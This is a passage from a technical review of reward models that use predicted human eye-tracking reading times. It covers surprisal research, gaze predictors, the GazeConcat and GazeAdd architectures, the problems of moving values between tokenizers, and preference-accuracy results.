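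Cekini and colleagues wanted to compare whole texts, so they averaged the predicted times over each text before computing the error. This scoring is less suitable for a reward model because mistakes on single words can cancel out. If people spend 200, 300 and 100 milliseconds on three words and the gaze predictor gives 300, 200 and 100, both averages are 200 and the error is zero, even though the prediction is wrong about which word is slowest. GazeReward passes on a value for every token, so the values must be right for each word.

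Cekini and colleagues then applied RoBERTa-RT to 496 articles and to versions that a language model had rewritten. The rewrites were shorter but had a higher predicted reading time per word. Because the reading times for the rewrites are all predictions, the comparison cannot show whether RoBERTa-RT is accurate on machine-written text.

A method that outperforms others in English may not do so in other languages. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) used linear regression to predict reading times from the internal vectors of language models, and compared the results with predictions from single numbers such as surprisal, the negative log probability of a word in its context. In English, vectors from the early layers tended to do better than surprisal for measures of the first pass through the text. In Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, a single number was often just as good or better. Lopez-Cardona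 and colleagues avoided the issue by removing all non-English text from OASST1, a collection of conversations with ranked answers, because both of their predictors were trained only on English.

Transfer to new readers also depends on what a predictor is designed to output. GazeReward's predictors give one average for all readers. A variant of Eyettention II also takes the reader's identity as input and learns a vector for each person, which would let it distinguish the accountant from the student in the earlier loan example. But it learns these vectors only for people in the training data. Deng and colleagues note that a group label could replace the individual one, and suggest generating scanpaths for a particular reading goal, such as summarising a text. A label for "choosing between two answers" would apply the same idea.

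EyeBench, a 2025 benchmark, systematically tests models on new texts and new readers. As Jakobi and colleagues explain, it measures how well models infer facts about readers from their eye movements, rather than how well they predict eye movements from text. *LEXIC* (2026), for instance, predicts whether a person understood a text. When both the text and the reader were new, its advantage over an older network was not statistically significant. This suggests that the combination is difficult, but it doesn't measure the error in predicting gaze from text.

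### Lists, code and mathematics

All these predictors were tested on ordinary prose, whereas chatbot answers often contain headings, numbered steps, tables, code and formulas. No one appears to have published an error figure for gaze prediction on long answers of this kind. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues could not compute one from their preference datasets, which have no eye-tracking data.

Formatted text may reach the predictor in a different form from the one readers see, and better training on prose would not solve this. A chat window shows a fraction as one number above another, but the predictor may receive a string of backslashes, braces and letters. It may also receive the asterisks around a bold word, which the reader never sees. In a table, people can look down a column to compare prices, but the predictor receives the text row by row. Code is less of a problem in HelpSteer2, the other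 preference dataset in GazeReward, because its creators filtered out prompts about programming.

Errors on such text may be systematic. If a predictor consistently assigned high values to symbols and list markers, its output would partly measure how much formatting an answer contains. Annotators' preferences may well depend on formatting, so that output could raise a reward model's preference accuracy even if the predicted reading times were wrong.

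## What predicted reading times encode

Even on ordinary prose, where gaze predictors work best, their output depends mainly on how hard each word is to process. A word's length, frequency, and predictability from the preceding text account for much of what researchers can explain about this difficulty. Psychologists call these properties the "big three", a term also used in the subtitle of *Oculomotor Behavior of L2 Readers with Typologically Distant L1 Background*, a paper on reading in a second language.

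### Length, frequency and surprisal

A long word often needs more than one fixation, and a rare word takes longer to recognise. Both properties stay the same wherever the word occurs. Predictability depends on the context, and researchers usually measure it as surprisal:

$$s(w_t) = -\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Surprisal theory (Hale, 2001; Levy, 2008) holds that the time needed to process a word grows with its surprisal, which is higher the less probable the word is in its context. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. "Treaty" is a fairly uncommon word, but its surprisal is low after "The two countries signed a peace".

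Researchers estimate the three influences together with a regression:

$$\text{RT}_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{length}_t + \beta_2\,\text{rarity}_t + \beta_3\,s(w_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here RT is the reading time, and rarity is $-\log_2 p(w_t)$, which has the same form as surprisal but ignores the context. The coefficients give the extra time per letter or per bit, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of the reading time that the three properties don't explain. Many studies add other terms. *Déjà Vu?* (2025), for example, includes the word's position because readers speed up towards the end of a paragraph.

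In *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) fitted such a regression to the eye movements of people reading the same 12 encyclopedic articles in different languages. They included the properties of the two previous words, since a hard word can slow reading of the next one. In every language, each additional bit of surprisal added between 2 and 4 milliseconds to gaze duration, the total time on a word before the eyes first leave it. Smith and Levy had earlier found 3.75 milliseconds in English. In the 11-language study, the previous word's surprisal added at most 2 milliseconds per bit.

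These effects are small. A word that is 1,024 times less probable in its context than another has 10 bits more surprisal and takes 20 to 40 milliseconds longer to read. An average fixation in OneStop lasts 192 milliseconds. Reading time also seems to increase linearly with surprisal. In 2.2 million data points, *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* found that a straight line fit about as well as more flexible curves.

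*The Natural Stories Corpus* (2017) gives a coefficient of 4.21 for word length, presumably in milliseconds per letter. This comes from a regression on length alone, and long words tend to be rare, so it probably includes part of the effect of frequency. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking* (2024) cites evidence that length and frequency both help to predict reading times even when surprisal is already in the regression, so neither is just a stand-in for surprisal.

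### How much of the variation they explain

*Lexical Processing Strongly Affects Reading Times But Not Skipping During Natural Reading* measured how much three influences contribute to gaze duration in three of the corpora behind GazeReward's predictors. The influences are surprisal, preview (what readers can make out of a word from the corner of the eye before they fixate it), and a group that combines properties of the fixated word, such as its frequency, with the position where the eyes landed. The table shows the percentage of variance that each explains and the others do not.

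| | Dundee | GECO | Provo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Preview | 1.91 | 1.59 | 0.93 |
| The word's own properties | 8.06 | 1.99 | 5.38 |

The three percentages add up to 10.8% in Dundee, 4.3% in GECO and 6.7% in Provo. The influences overlap, so together they explain somewhat more than this, but most of the variation probably remains unexplained.

Some of the remainder is noise, because people differ in speed and the same person does not always read a word in the same way. There seems to be no established figure for how much. But a rough calculation shows how strongly the answer depends on the number of readers. Suppose again that individual times for a word have a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, and that the true averages of different words have a standard deviation of 70. With $n$ readers, the share of variance that reflects real differences between words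 is

$$\frac{70^2}{70^2 + 200^2/n}.$$

*The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) reports how many readers typically contribute to the average for a word. These counts are lower than the number of participants, partly because people skip words.

| | Readers per word | Share due to differences between words |
|---|---|---|
| A single reading | 1 | 11% |
| GECO | 7 | 46% |
| ZuCo 1, Wikipedia | 9 | 52% |
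| Provo | 49 | 86% |

With these assumed values, noise makes up 89% of the variance in single readings but only 14% in Provo's averages. This helps explain why the big three can look weak in one study and strong in another. The percentages above for Dundee, GECO and Provo describe individual readings. In the 2021 contest, which used averages, four simple word properties achieved most of RoBERTa's improvement over the median. Averaging preserves the variation that readers share, which in ordinary prose comes mostly from the difficulty of the words.

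Whether readers skip a word depends even more on simple properties. *Lexical Processing* found that a word's length and its distance from the previous fixation account for 94% of the variation in skipping that the analysis could explain. One of the RoBERTa predictor's five outputs is the proportion of readers who fixated a word, so this output is probably in large part an estimate of word length.

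### Why larger language models fit reading times worse

Surprisal has to come from a language model, and the size of that model affects how well surprisal predicts reading times. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) computed surprisal with 17 pretrained models from three families, ranging from about 124 million to 66 billion parameters, and used it to predict reading times for the Natural Stories and Dundee corpora. In each family the smallest model gave the best fit, and the fit became steadily worse as the models grew. Earlier studies of small models had found that better language models gave a better fit.

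The problem was most severe for names, other nouns and adjectives. A large language model easily predicts "Presley" after "Elvis", but people still need time to process the name, so the regression predicts too short a reading time for such words. Because surprisal values are generally lower, the regression also assigns more milliseconds to each bit, and therefore predicts too long a time for some function words, such as conjunctions.

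Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, traced the effect to rare words. They divided the words of four corpora into five groups by frequency and found that the fit to reading times worsened most with model size in the rarest group. They also tested one model family at different points in its training. The fit improved for about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens, and then worsened as the models learned to predict rare words better than people can.

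Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, had already found that the fit to reading times peaked at about two billion training tokens. They attributed the effect mainly to the amount of training text, whereas in their 2022 paper they had given more weight to the number of parameters. Other researchers' results support the general finding. In *Large-scale evidence*, the smallest GPT-2 predicted reading times better than GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters.

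Riccio and Maturo cite a more recent study, published in 2025 by Kuribayashi and colleagues, in which surprisal from a model's intermediate layers fitted reading times better than surprisal from the final layer. Riccio and Maturo themselves measured how deep in the network the prediction of each word settles. Among equally surprising words, people spent longer on those whose predictions settled in later layers. The improvement over surprisal in predicting reading times was small, however, and varied widely across the eight corpora.

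The model-size finding does not transfer directly to gaze predictors, because it concerns surprisal from language models that were not trained on reading times. Li and Rudzicz did train RoBERTa on reading times, so it could learn that people read names and rare words slowly. Huang and Hollenstein's network uses T5's word vectors but no word probabilities. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that a larger pretrained network would automatically make a better gaze predictor.

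Developers usually build reward models from large language models, whose word probabilities understate how much rare words and names slow readers down. A gaze predictor could supply a more realistic estimate of that difficulty, though the estimate would not show whether the answer is good.

### Gaze on preference data

In *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025) ran a gaze predictor over the prompts of OASST2, a later version of the conversations used in GazeReward, and averaged the predicted gaze for each part of speech. The table shows some of their results. Its last two columns are an added check, explained below.

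| Part of speech | Reported mean gaze | Grammatical tags in the row | Mean divided by tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 0.2697 | 6 | 0.045 |
| Nouns | 0.2295 | 4 | 0.057 |
| Adverbs | 0.1466 | 3 | 0.049 |
| Adjectives | 0.1355 | 3 | 0.045 |
| Punctuation | 0.1316 | 3 | 0.044 |
| Determiners ("the", "a") | 0.0376 | 1 | 0.038 |
| "to" | 0.0122 | 1 | 0.012 |

Galliamov and colleagues conclude that the predictor gives higher values to words rich in content, and suggest that this may help explain their results in training chatbots. The mean predicted value for verbs is seven times that for determiners, which fits their conclusion. But verbs and nouns are also longer and rarer than words like "the", so a predictor that had learned only length and frequency would produce a similar ranking.

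The size of the differences may also be an artefact of how the paper's table merges the tagger's several kinds of verb, noun, adjective and adverb. The merged rows may contain sums of the means for each tag instead of true means. All the highest values are in merged rows, and dividing each by the number of tags merged brings nearly all of them close to the rest. Nouns then get only about one and a half times as much gaze as determiners. The paper describes the values as means, so this is only a suspicion, but it makes the ratio between verbs and determiners unreliable.

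Galliamov and colleagues added up the predicted values of all the tokens in a word, which could also exaggerate the differences. If a predictor gives every token a full value, as Huang and Hollenstein's does, "astrophotography" gets 11.23 + 11.49 + 10.16 = 32.88, about three times the value of an equally slow one-token word. Tokenisers tend to split long and rare words, so adding up the values would strengthen the influence of length and frequency.

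Measured gaze also depends on word length, even when people are judging answers. In OASST-ETC, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that word length correlated with total reading time at 0.43, with first fixation duration at 0.39 and with number of fixations at 0.46. Squaring the first correlation suggests that length alone accounts for very roughly 18% of the variation in total reading time. For responses on which the annotators agreed unanimously, the correlation was 0.49. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because the chosen responses had slightly longer words than the rejected ones and shorter reading times per word.

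### What else slows readers down

Several influences on reading seem to go beyond the big three. *Large-scale evidence* lists the distance between grammatically related words, the effect of having just read a related word, and garden-path sentences, which readers initially misinterpret. In "While the nurse bathed the baby slept soundly", most people first take "the baby" as the object of "bathed" and have to revise at "slept". Surprisal rises at such words, but Oh and Schuler (2022) cite two studies in which it severely underestimated how much people slow down.

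Such influences could be related to the quality of an answer. People may reread a sentence because it is badly constructed, or pause at a pronoun that could refer to two things. They may go back when one step of an explanation does not follow from the last, and hurry through a paragraph irrelevant to their question. A count of long and rare words would not capture any of this, which is a good argument for recording the gaze of people who judge answers.

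It is a weaker argument for predicted gaze, because a predictor can learn an effect only if the effect remains after averaging across readers and occurs often enough in the training text. Averaging preserves the effect of rereading better in some measures than in others. Suppose four people reach "slept", and each rereads a different earlier word ("While", "nurse", "bathed" or "baby") for 400 milliseconds before continuing to "soundly". The rereading adds 100 milliseconds to the average total reading time of each of those four words and nothing to that of "slept". It adds the full 400 milliseconds to the average go-past time of "slept".

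The RoBERTa predictor outputs go-past time, so it could in principle identify the word where readers became confused. Huang and Hollenstein's predictor outputs only total reading time, in which the confusion appears as small increases across earlier words. But the RoBERTa predictor was trained on little text, and the film reviews and Wikipedia biographies it was trained on probably contain few garden-path sentences.

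Links between sentences are even harder for the RoBERTa predictor to learn, because most of its training sentences appeared alone on the screen. Huang and Hollenstein's data come mostly from people reading a novel or newspaper articles, so the reading times do reflect the influence of earlier sentences. The network trained on these data may have learned simple effects, such as faster reading of a word that has just occurred. Learning to recognise a gap in an argument from the reading times of single words would be much harder.

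Lopez-Cardona and colleagues give the predictor the user's prompt along with the answer, but its training data contain no examples of people reading a question and then an answer to it. The predictor therefore couldn't have learned from those data that people whose goal is to find an answer might skim whatever doesn't address the question.

### Two answers that are equally easy to read

Suppose a user asks whether Uranus or Neptune is wider. The answer "Uranus is slightly wider, but Neptune is heavier" is true, and "Neptune is slightly wider, but Uranus is heavier" is false. Both answers contain the same eight words, so their total word length and word rarity are identical.

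The two answers could still differ in surprisal. Suppose a language model that has learned a little astronomy gives "Uranus" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "Neptune" a probability of 0.25. Their surprisals are 1 bit and 2 bits. If the remaining words are about equally predictable in both answers, then at 3 milliseconds per bit the false answer takes 3 milliseconds longer to read in total. The predictor's ordinary errors would easily hide such a small difference.

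A larger difference would not be reliable evidence of falsehood either, because surprisal measures how unexpected a text is, not whether it is true. Many texts repeat the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, so a language model may assign the myth lower surprisal than the correction. A reward model that had learned to penalise long predicted reading times would then favour the myth.

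Someone who knows the facts about the planets may stop at "wider" in the false answer, go back to "Neptune" and reread the question, while someone who doesn't know them may read both answers the same way. An eye-tracker could record the first person's doubt at the word that caused it. To predict that doubt, a model would need training data from people who noticed false statements, and newspaper articles, Wikipedia sentences and a detective novel contain few false statements to notice.

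Now suppose the answer is "Uranus is slightly wider than Neptune, but it is heavier." The sentence is true if "it" means Neptune and false if "it" means Uranus. Readers may hesitate over the pronoun whether or not they know anything about planets. Because the difficulty comes from the wording and would affect many readers, a predictor with enough examples could learn to assign longer reading times to such sentences. Predicted gaze is therefore more likely to help a reward model detect unclear writing than false claims.

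## How predicted gaze enters the reward model

GazeReward turns each token's predicted reading measures into a vector of the same length as the reward model's text vectors, so the model can process gaze in the same way as ordinary tokens. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tested two ways of combining the gaze vectors with the text, GazeConcat and GazeAdd. Lee and colleagues used both methods but changed the reading times before the network converts them into vectors.

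### From a preference pair to gaze features

The preference pairs come from OASST1 and HelpSteer2. In OASST1, volunteers ranked several replies to the same message, and Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took the two most distinct as the chosen and rejected responses. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the more helpful response counts as chosen. The training data contain 6,567 pairs from OASST1 and 5,938 from HelpSteer2, and the final test uses another 416 and 364 pairs, respectively.

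The reward model processes the two responses separately, each preceded by the prompt. A chat template adds marks to show where the user's message ends and the answer begins. These marks don't occur in the reading corpora, so GazeReward removes them before running the gaze predictor.

The predictor returns a table $F$ with $w$ rows, one for each of its tokens, and $f$ columns, one for each reading measure. The experiments use three sets of measures:

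| Name in the paper | Gaze predictor | Measures per token |
|---|---|---|
| fcomb1 | Huang and Hollenstein | TRT |
| fcomb2.5 | Li and Rudzicz | nFix, FFD, GPT, TRT, fixProp |
| fcomb2.2 | Li and Rudzicz | TRT, FFD |

### The projector

A small network called the projector turns each row of $F$ into a vector of length $d$, the width of the reward model. For Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, $d$ is 4,096. Leaving out dropout, the projector computes

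$$p(x) = W_2\,\text{ReLU}\big(\text{LN}(W_1 x + b_1)\big) + b_2,$$

where $x$ holds the one to five measures of a token. The first layer, $W_1$ and $b_1$, turns them into 128 numbers. Layer normalisation (LN) shifts and rescales these so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the second layer, $W_2$ and $b_2$, produces the 4,096 numbers of the gaze vector. During training, dropout also sets a random 10% of the values to zero before the second layer and 30% after it, which discourages the network from relying on any single value.

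Almost all of the projector's parameters are in the second layer, which has 128 × 4,096 weights and 4,096 biases, or about 0.53 million parameters. The paper's main text mentions two normalisation layers, but the printed code has only one. The reported total of 0.53 million matches the code, because a second normalisation layer at the end would raise it to 0.54 million.

Layer normalisation has a side effect when total reading time is the only measure. For a reading time $t$, the first layer outputs $t\,w + b$, where $w$ and $b$ are lists of 128 numbers. Rescaling keeps the direction of this vector but discards its length. As $t$ grows, the direction approaches that of $w$, and further increases hardly change it. With the default starting values in PyTorch, the software used here, $w$ and $b$ are random vectors of similar length and nearly at right angles. The direction therefore turns away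 from $b$ by an angle of roughly $\arctan t$:

| Predicted TRT (level) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 0° | 45° | 72° | 81° | 85° |

The difference between levels 0 and 1 is about ten times as large as the difference between levels 6 and 11. Later layers can amplify small differences, but training probably changes the first layer very little. Training on OASST1 takes about 1,640 updates at a learning rate of 0.00005, and the optimiser rarely moves a parameter by much more than the learning rate in one update, so a weight would move by about 0.08 at most. The starting values range from −1 to 1. These figures are estimates based on the printed code. Dividing the reading times by a constant beforehand would reduce the problem, but the paper doesn't describe such a step.

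When the reward model uses all five measures from the RoBERTa predictor, fixation proportion probably has the most influence at first, because it averages 67 on a scale of 100 while most words' reading times are near the bottom of their scales. If so, word length would strongly affect the gaze vectors.

### GazeConcat and GazeAdd

Let $H$ contain the reward model's vectors for the $n$ tokens of the prompt and response, and let $G = p(F)$ contain the $w$ gaze vectors. GazeConcat puts the gaze vectors in front of the text:

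$$Z_{\text{concat}} = [\,e_{\text{start}};\ G;\ e_{\text{end}};\ H\,]$$

Here $e_{\text{start}}$ and $e_{\text{end}}$ are the vectors of two new special tokens that mark the beginning and end of the gaze block. They start out random, and training adjusts them. The input now has $w + n + 2$ positions, about twice as many as the text alone.

GazeAdd keeps the original length and adds one gaze vector to each text vector:

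$$Z_{\text{add}} = \tilde{G} + H$$

The tilde indicates that GazeAdd first has to convert the reading measures to the reward model's tokens, so that $\tilde{G}$ also has $n$ rows.

The T5 tokenizer used by Huang and Hollenstein's predictor splits "Astrophotography is fun" into five tokens ("Astro", "photo", "graphy", "is", "fun"). Llama 3 splits it into six ("Ast", "roph", "ot", "ography", "is", "fun"). Without the chat template, GazeConcat has 5 + 6 + 2 = 13 positions and GazeAdd has 6.

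The two methods make different information easy to use. In Llama 3 and Mistral, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. Because GazeConcat puts the gaze block before the text, the text can use the whole gaze block, but the gaze block cannot use the text. A gaze vector contains reading measures but not the word they belong to. To learn that "fun" has a short reading time, the model has to match the fifth gaze position to the sixth text position. The next split word may shift this alignment again, and the chat template's special tokens also shift it. Averaging over the whole gaze block requires no matching, so GazeConcat probably makes it easier to learn how hard a text is overall than which words are hard.

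Lopez-Cardona and colleagues suggest that separating gaze from text with the two special tokens helps the model process both more robustly.

GazeAdd combines each reading measure with its token, so the reward model doesn't have to match measures to tokens. But the model receives only the sum, and has to separate the gaze contribution from the token's. Because the projector has biases, $p(0)$ is not a zero vector, and GazeAdd adds it even to the chat template markers, which have no reading measures. With the RoBERTa predictor, it adds the same vector to the later tokens of split words, so the gaze input also partly indicates where words begin.

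Predicted gaze could also be used to modify the attention mask, which controls how positions use information from each other, but Lopez-Cardona and colleagues leave this to future work.

### Moving reading times between tokenizers

GazeAdd needs one set of measures for every token of the reward model, but the predictor has its own tokenizer. The conversion goes through whole words. Software first finds the tokens that make up each word in both tokenizers. Suppose a word consists of the set of tokens $A$ in the predictor and the set $B$ in the reward model. For Huang and Hollenstein's predictor, GazeReward adds up the values in $A$ and divides the sum equally among the tokens in $B$:

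$$\tilde{x}_j = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in A} x_i \quad \text{for every } j \text{ in } B$$

In the paper's example, the values for the three T5 tokens of "astrophotography" (11.23, 11.49 and 10.16) add up to 32.88. The example lists five Llama tokens for the word, so each gets 32.88 / 5 = 6.58.

For the RoBERTa predictor, GazeReward moves the value of the word's first token to the word's first token in the other tokenizer and sets the rest to zero. In the example, the five values are 24.53, 0, 0, 0 and 0.

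The first of those five Llama tokens appears to be a line break that the software attached to the word. If so, the line break gets the entire RoBERTa value, and the tokens that spell "astrophotography" get zero. In the other version, leaving out the line break would raise the value per token from 6.58 to 8.22. Chatbot answers often contain line breaks, particularly before list items and paragraphs, so such errors could be frequent.

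Huang and Hollenstein trained their predictor with each token's target set to the highest level among its characters, so every token of a split word usually has the whole word's level as its target. This is why the three values for "astrophotography" are all close to 11. Adding them up would be correct if each token instead had its own share of the word's reading time. The paper's simpler illustration works this way: one token takes one second and another takes two, so three tokens in the other tokenizer get one second each.

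Adding them up counts the same difficulty three times, and dividing by five then makes the result too small. In general, a word with level $L$ that has $|A|$ tokens in the predictor and $|B|$ in the reward model gets a value of about $L \times |A| / |B|$ per token:

| Level of the word | T5 tokens | Llama tokens | Value per Llama token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 11 | 3 | 5 | 6.6 |
| 11 | 1 | 2 | 5.5 |
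| 11 | 2 | 1 | 22 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

By this rule, an ordinary word with level 7 looks harder than "astrophotography", which is near the top of the scale. To reverse the training procedure properly, GazeReward could give every Llama token of the word either the average of the three values, 10.96, or the highest, 11.49.

This criticism is inferred from the written descriptions of the two procedures. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues do not discuss the issue, and their released code may differ from the paper's description. If the description is accurate, the gaze feature in this version of GazeAdd depends partly on how two tokenizers split words. T5's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens and Llama 3's about 128,000, so Llama 3 keeps many words whole that T5 splits. These words tend to be fairly long or uncommon, and their values would be too high. If word length and rarity are related to preference,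 the feature would be too, but not because of anything the predictor learned from readers.

GazeConcat avoids this problem because it doesn't need equal numbers of tokens. GazeAdd results for Mistral are missing because its tokenizer lacked some functions the conversion requires.

### What training changes

Fine-tuning all of a large model's weights takes a lot of memory, so Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used QLoRA. This method stores the original weights in a compressed 4-bit format, keeps them frozen, and trains small additional matrices called adapters. For a weight matrix $W$, the model uses

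$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. With $r = 8$ and $\alpha = 32$, an adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The table shows what happens to each part of the system. The sizes are for Llama 3 8B and partly follow from its published dimensions.

| Part | During training | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze predictor | frozen | 17.5 million or 125 million |
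| Original transformer layers | frozen | about 7 billion |
| Adapters | trained | 65,536 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix |
| Embedding layer | trained | about 525 million |
| Projector | trained | 0.53 million |
| Reward head | trained from scratch | about 4,100 |

The embedding layer holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. If a token's predicted reading time were always the same, GazeAdd would always add the same vector to that token, and training the embedding layer could produce the same change without gaze. Only the part of the prediction that varies with context lets GazeAdd make a change that the embedding layer cannot reproduce. The projector may still make a fixed change easier to learn, because it treats tokens with similar reading times alike, including those that are rare in the preference data.

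For comparison, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues trained the same base models on the same pairs without gaze. In the conference version of the paper, they note that the gaze models have slightly more parameters than these baselines. The projector's half a million parameters are negligible next to eight billion, but the embedding layer could be a more serious difference. They explain that they trained this layer because the chat template and GazeConcat introduce new tokens. Llama 3 8B Instruct already has the tokens of its chat template, so its baseline has no new ones. If the baseline's embedding layer therefore stayed frozen, the gaze version would have had about 525 million more trainable parameters. The paper's wording suggests that the layer was trainable in every version, but the paper doesn't say so.

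The researchers trained the models with the ordinary pairwise loss, using batches of eight pairs and two passes over the data. The paper gives the learning rate as 0.0005 in one place and 0.00005 in another. The lower value is almost certainly right, since only it was among the values tested. The researchers set aside 15% of the training data for validation and kept the version of each model with the lowest validation loss. They tuned the settings for GazeConcat and the baseline and reused them for GazeAdd, so GazeAdd might do somewhat better with its own settings. Each run took between 20 and 50 hours on one GPU.

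Lee and colleagues followed this set-up closely. They excluded inputs longer than 5,000 characters for OASST1 and 10,000 for HelpSteer2, partly to match the released GazeReward code. These limits removed between 3% and 4% of the pairs. This left 7,351 HelpSteer2 pairs, the same number as in GazeReward, so both studies probably used the same limit for that dataset.

### Spreading reading time over neighbouring tokens

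Readers see more than the word they are looking at. To measure how much more, psychologists use a computer to mask the text outside a small window around the point of fixation, which moves with the eyes, and widen the window until people read as well as they do without a mask. The resulting region is called the perceptual span. In languages written from left to right, it extends 3 or 4 letters to the left of the fixated point and 14 or 15 to the right. Lee and colleagues take these figures from a 2014 review by the psychologist Keith Rayner. They also cite Legge and colleagues (2001), who found that people recognise letters less accurately the further the letters are from the point of fixation, and described the decline with a bell curve that can be wider on one side than the other.

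GazeReward assigns each predicted reading time only to its own token. Lee and colleagues argue that this ignores the words people read without looking directly at them. Readers skip many short words but often recognise them while looking at the word before. Lee and colleagues therefore spread each token's total reading time over its neighbours, in a step added between the gaze predictor and the projector. This step uses only Huang and Hollenstein's predictor.

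The weight that token $i$ receives from token $j$ is

$$k_{j \to i} = \exp\left(-\frac{(i-j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \begin{cases}\sigma_{\text{left}} & \text{if } i < j\\ \sigma_{\text{right}} & \text{if } i \ge j\end{cases}$$

so $\sigma_{\text{left}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{right}}$ control how far the reading time spreads on each side. The method then divides the weights from each token $j$ by their sum, $K_j$, and each token $i$ adds up what it receives from all $S$ tokens in the text:

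$$K_j = k_{j \to 1} + k_{j \to 2} + \dots + k_{j \to S}, \qquad g_i = \sum_{j=1}^{S} \frac{k_{j \to i}}{K_j}\,\text{TRT}_j$$

With a width of 1 on the left and 4 on the right, the weight before division is 1 for the token itself, 0.61 one token to the left, 0.97 one token to the right and 0.61 four tokens to the right. In the middle of a long text, these weights add up to about 6.27. After dividing by this sum, only 16% of a token's reading time stays on that token, while 12% goes to tokens on its left and 72% to tokens on its right.

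Suppose a text consists of just three tokens, "the ambiguous treaty", with predicted reading times of 2, 10 and 4:

| | the | ambiguous | treaty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received from "the" | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Received from "ambiguous" | 2.36 | 3.88 | 3.76 | 10 |
| Received from "treaty" | 0.31 | 1.39 | 2.30 | 4 |
| New value | 3.37 | 5.95 | 6.68 | 16 |

The total is still 16 because the division preserves the total reading time. Any benefit must therefore come from how the predicted reading time is distributed across the tokens of the prompt and answer, not from a change in the total. The highest value has moved from "ambiguous" to "treaty", although "ambiguous" is the harder word. Since most of the spreading goes to the right, a token's new value depends mainly on the tokens before it. The feature now reflects the difficulty of a short passage more than that of a single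 word.

Spreading also reduces noise. If the predictor's errors on neighbouring tokens were independent, the weights above would cut their standard deviation to roughly a third in the middle of a text, about as much as a plain average over nine tokens. Lee and colleagues' results vary less between training runs, which they suggest is because a single wrong value affects the reward model less.

The curve resembles the perceptual span only loosely. Fifteen letters cover about three English words, but with a right width of 4, the curve assigns about 30% of a token's reading time to tokens more than three places to the right. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that measuring distance in letters might be more realistic, but say they used tokens because the gaze predictor does.

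The widths of 1 and 4 are only an illustration. In the main experiments both widths start at 1, and training adjusts them together with the reward model. They have their own learning rate of 0.05, a thousand times higher than for the other parameters. At the ordinary rate, they would have stayed close to 1. These are the averages and standard deviations over six runs:

| Preference data | Reward model and method | Left width | Right width |
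|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B, GazeConcat | 0.80 ± 0.56 | 3.47 ± 2.13 |
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B Instruct, GazeConcat | 1.62 ± 1.18 | 2.25 ± 1.71 |
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B, GazeAdd | 0.64 ± 0.23 | 0.80 ± 0.31 |
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B Instruct, GazeAdd | 0.58 ± 0.21 | 1.99 ± 1.17 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B, GazeConcat | 3.18 ± 2.34 | 1.85 ± 2.01 |
| UltraFeedback | Llama 3 8B, GazeConcat | 1.48 ± 1.69 | 3.79 ± 1.94 |

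The right width is larger on average in five of the six cases, which Lee and colleagues consider consistent with human attention. They avoid calling it an estimate of human attention, and the evidence for a connection is weak. The widths vary a lot between runs, and HelpSteer2 shows the opposite pattern. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated the responses, the right width is more than twice the left, which suggests that this pattern can arise without human readers judging the responses.

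Lee and colleagues also compared their curves with OB1-reader, a computer model of reading in which attention covers several words at once. For each position near the fixated word, they compared the attention OB1-reader allocates with the reading time their method allocates. The rank correlation was 0.91 with the learned widths, 0.90 with equal widths on both sides, and 0.46 without spreading. OB1-reader was set to spread attention four times as far to the right as to the left, so the comparison tests agreement with a theory of reading, not with new data from readers.

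The difference between 0.91 and 0.90 is small, as it was in the reward model, where one learned width for both sides predicted preferences almost as well as two. Most of the benefit may therefore come from smoothing the predicted reading times, which would not need to resemble the human eye to help.

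## Reported gains in predicting preferences

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues trained each reward model, with and without gaze, three times with different random seeds. Of their three base models, Llama 3 8B Instruct had already gone through alignment training, while Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B had not. The table shows average preference accuracy in percent on the 416 test pairs from OASST1 and the 364 from HelpSteer2. "TRT alone" comes from Huang and Hollenstein's predictor, and the other measures come from the RoBERTa predictor.

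| | OASST1, Llama 3 8B Instruct | OASST1, Llama 3 8B | OASST1, Mistral 7B | HelpSteer2, Llama 3 8B Instruct | HelpSteer2, Llama 3 8B | HelpSteer2, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 65.9 | 65.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 | 53.3 | 54.1 |
| GazeConcat, TRT alone | 69.0 | 69.3 | 67.6 | 61.1 | 59.1 | 57.6 |
| GazeConcat, five measures | 70.2 | 71.5 | 70.2 | 58.5 | 60.3 | 58.7 |
| GazeConcat, TRT and FFD | 70.0 | 71.2 | 71.0 | 60.6 | 57.9 | 56.0 |
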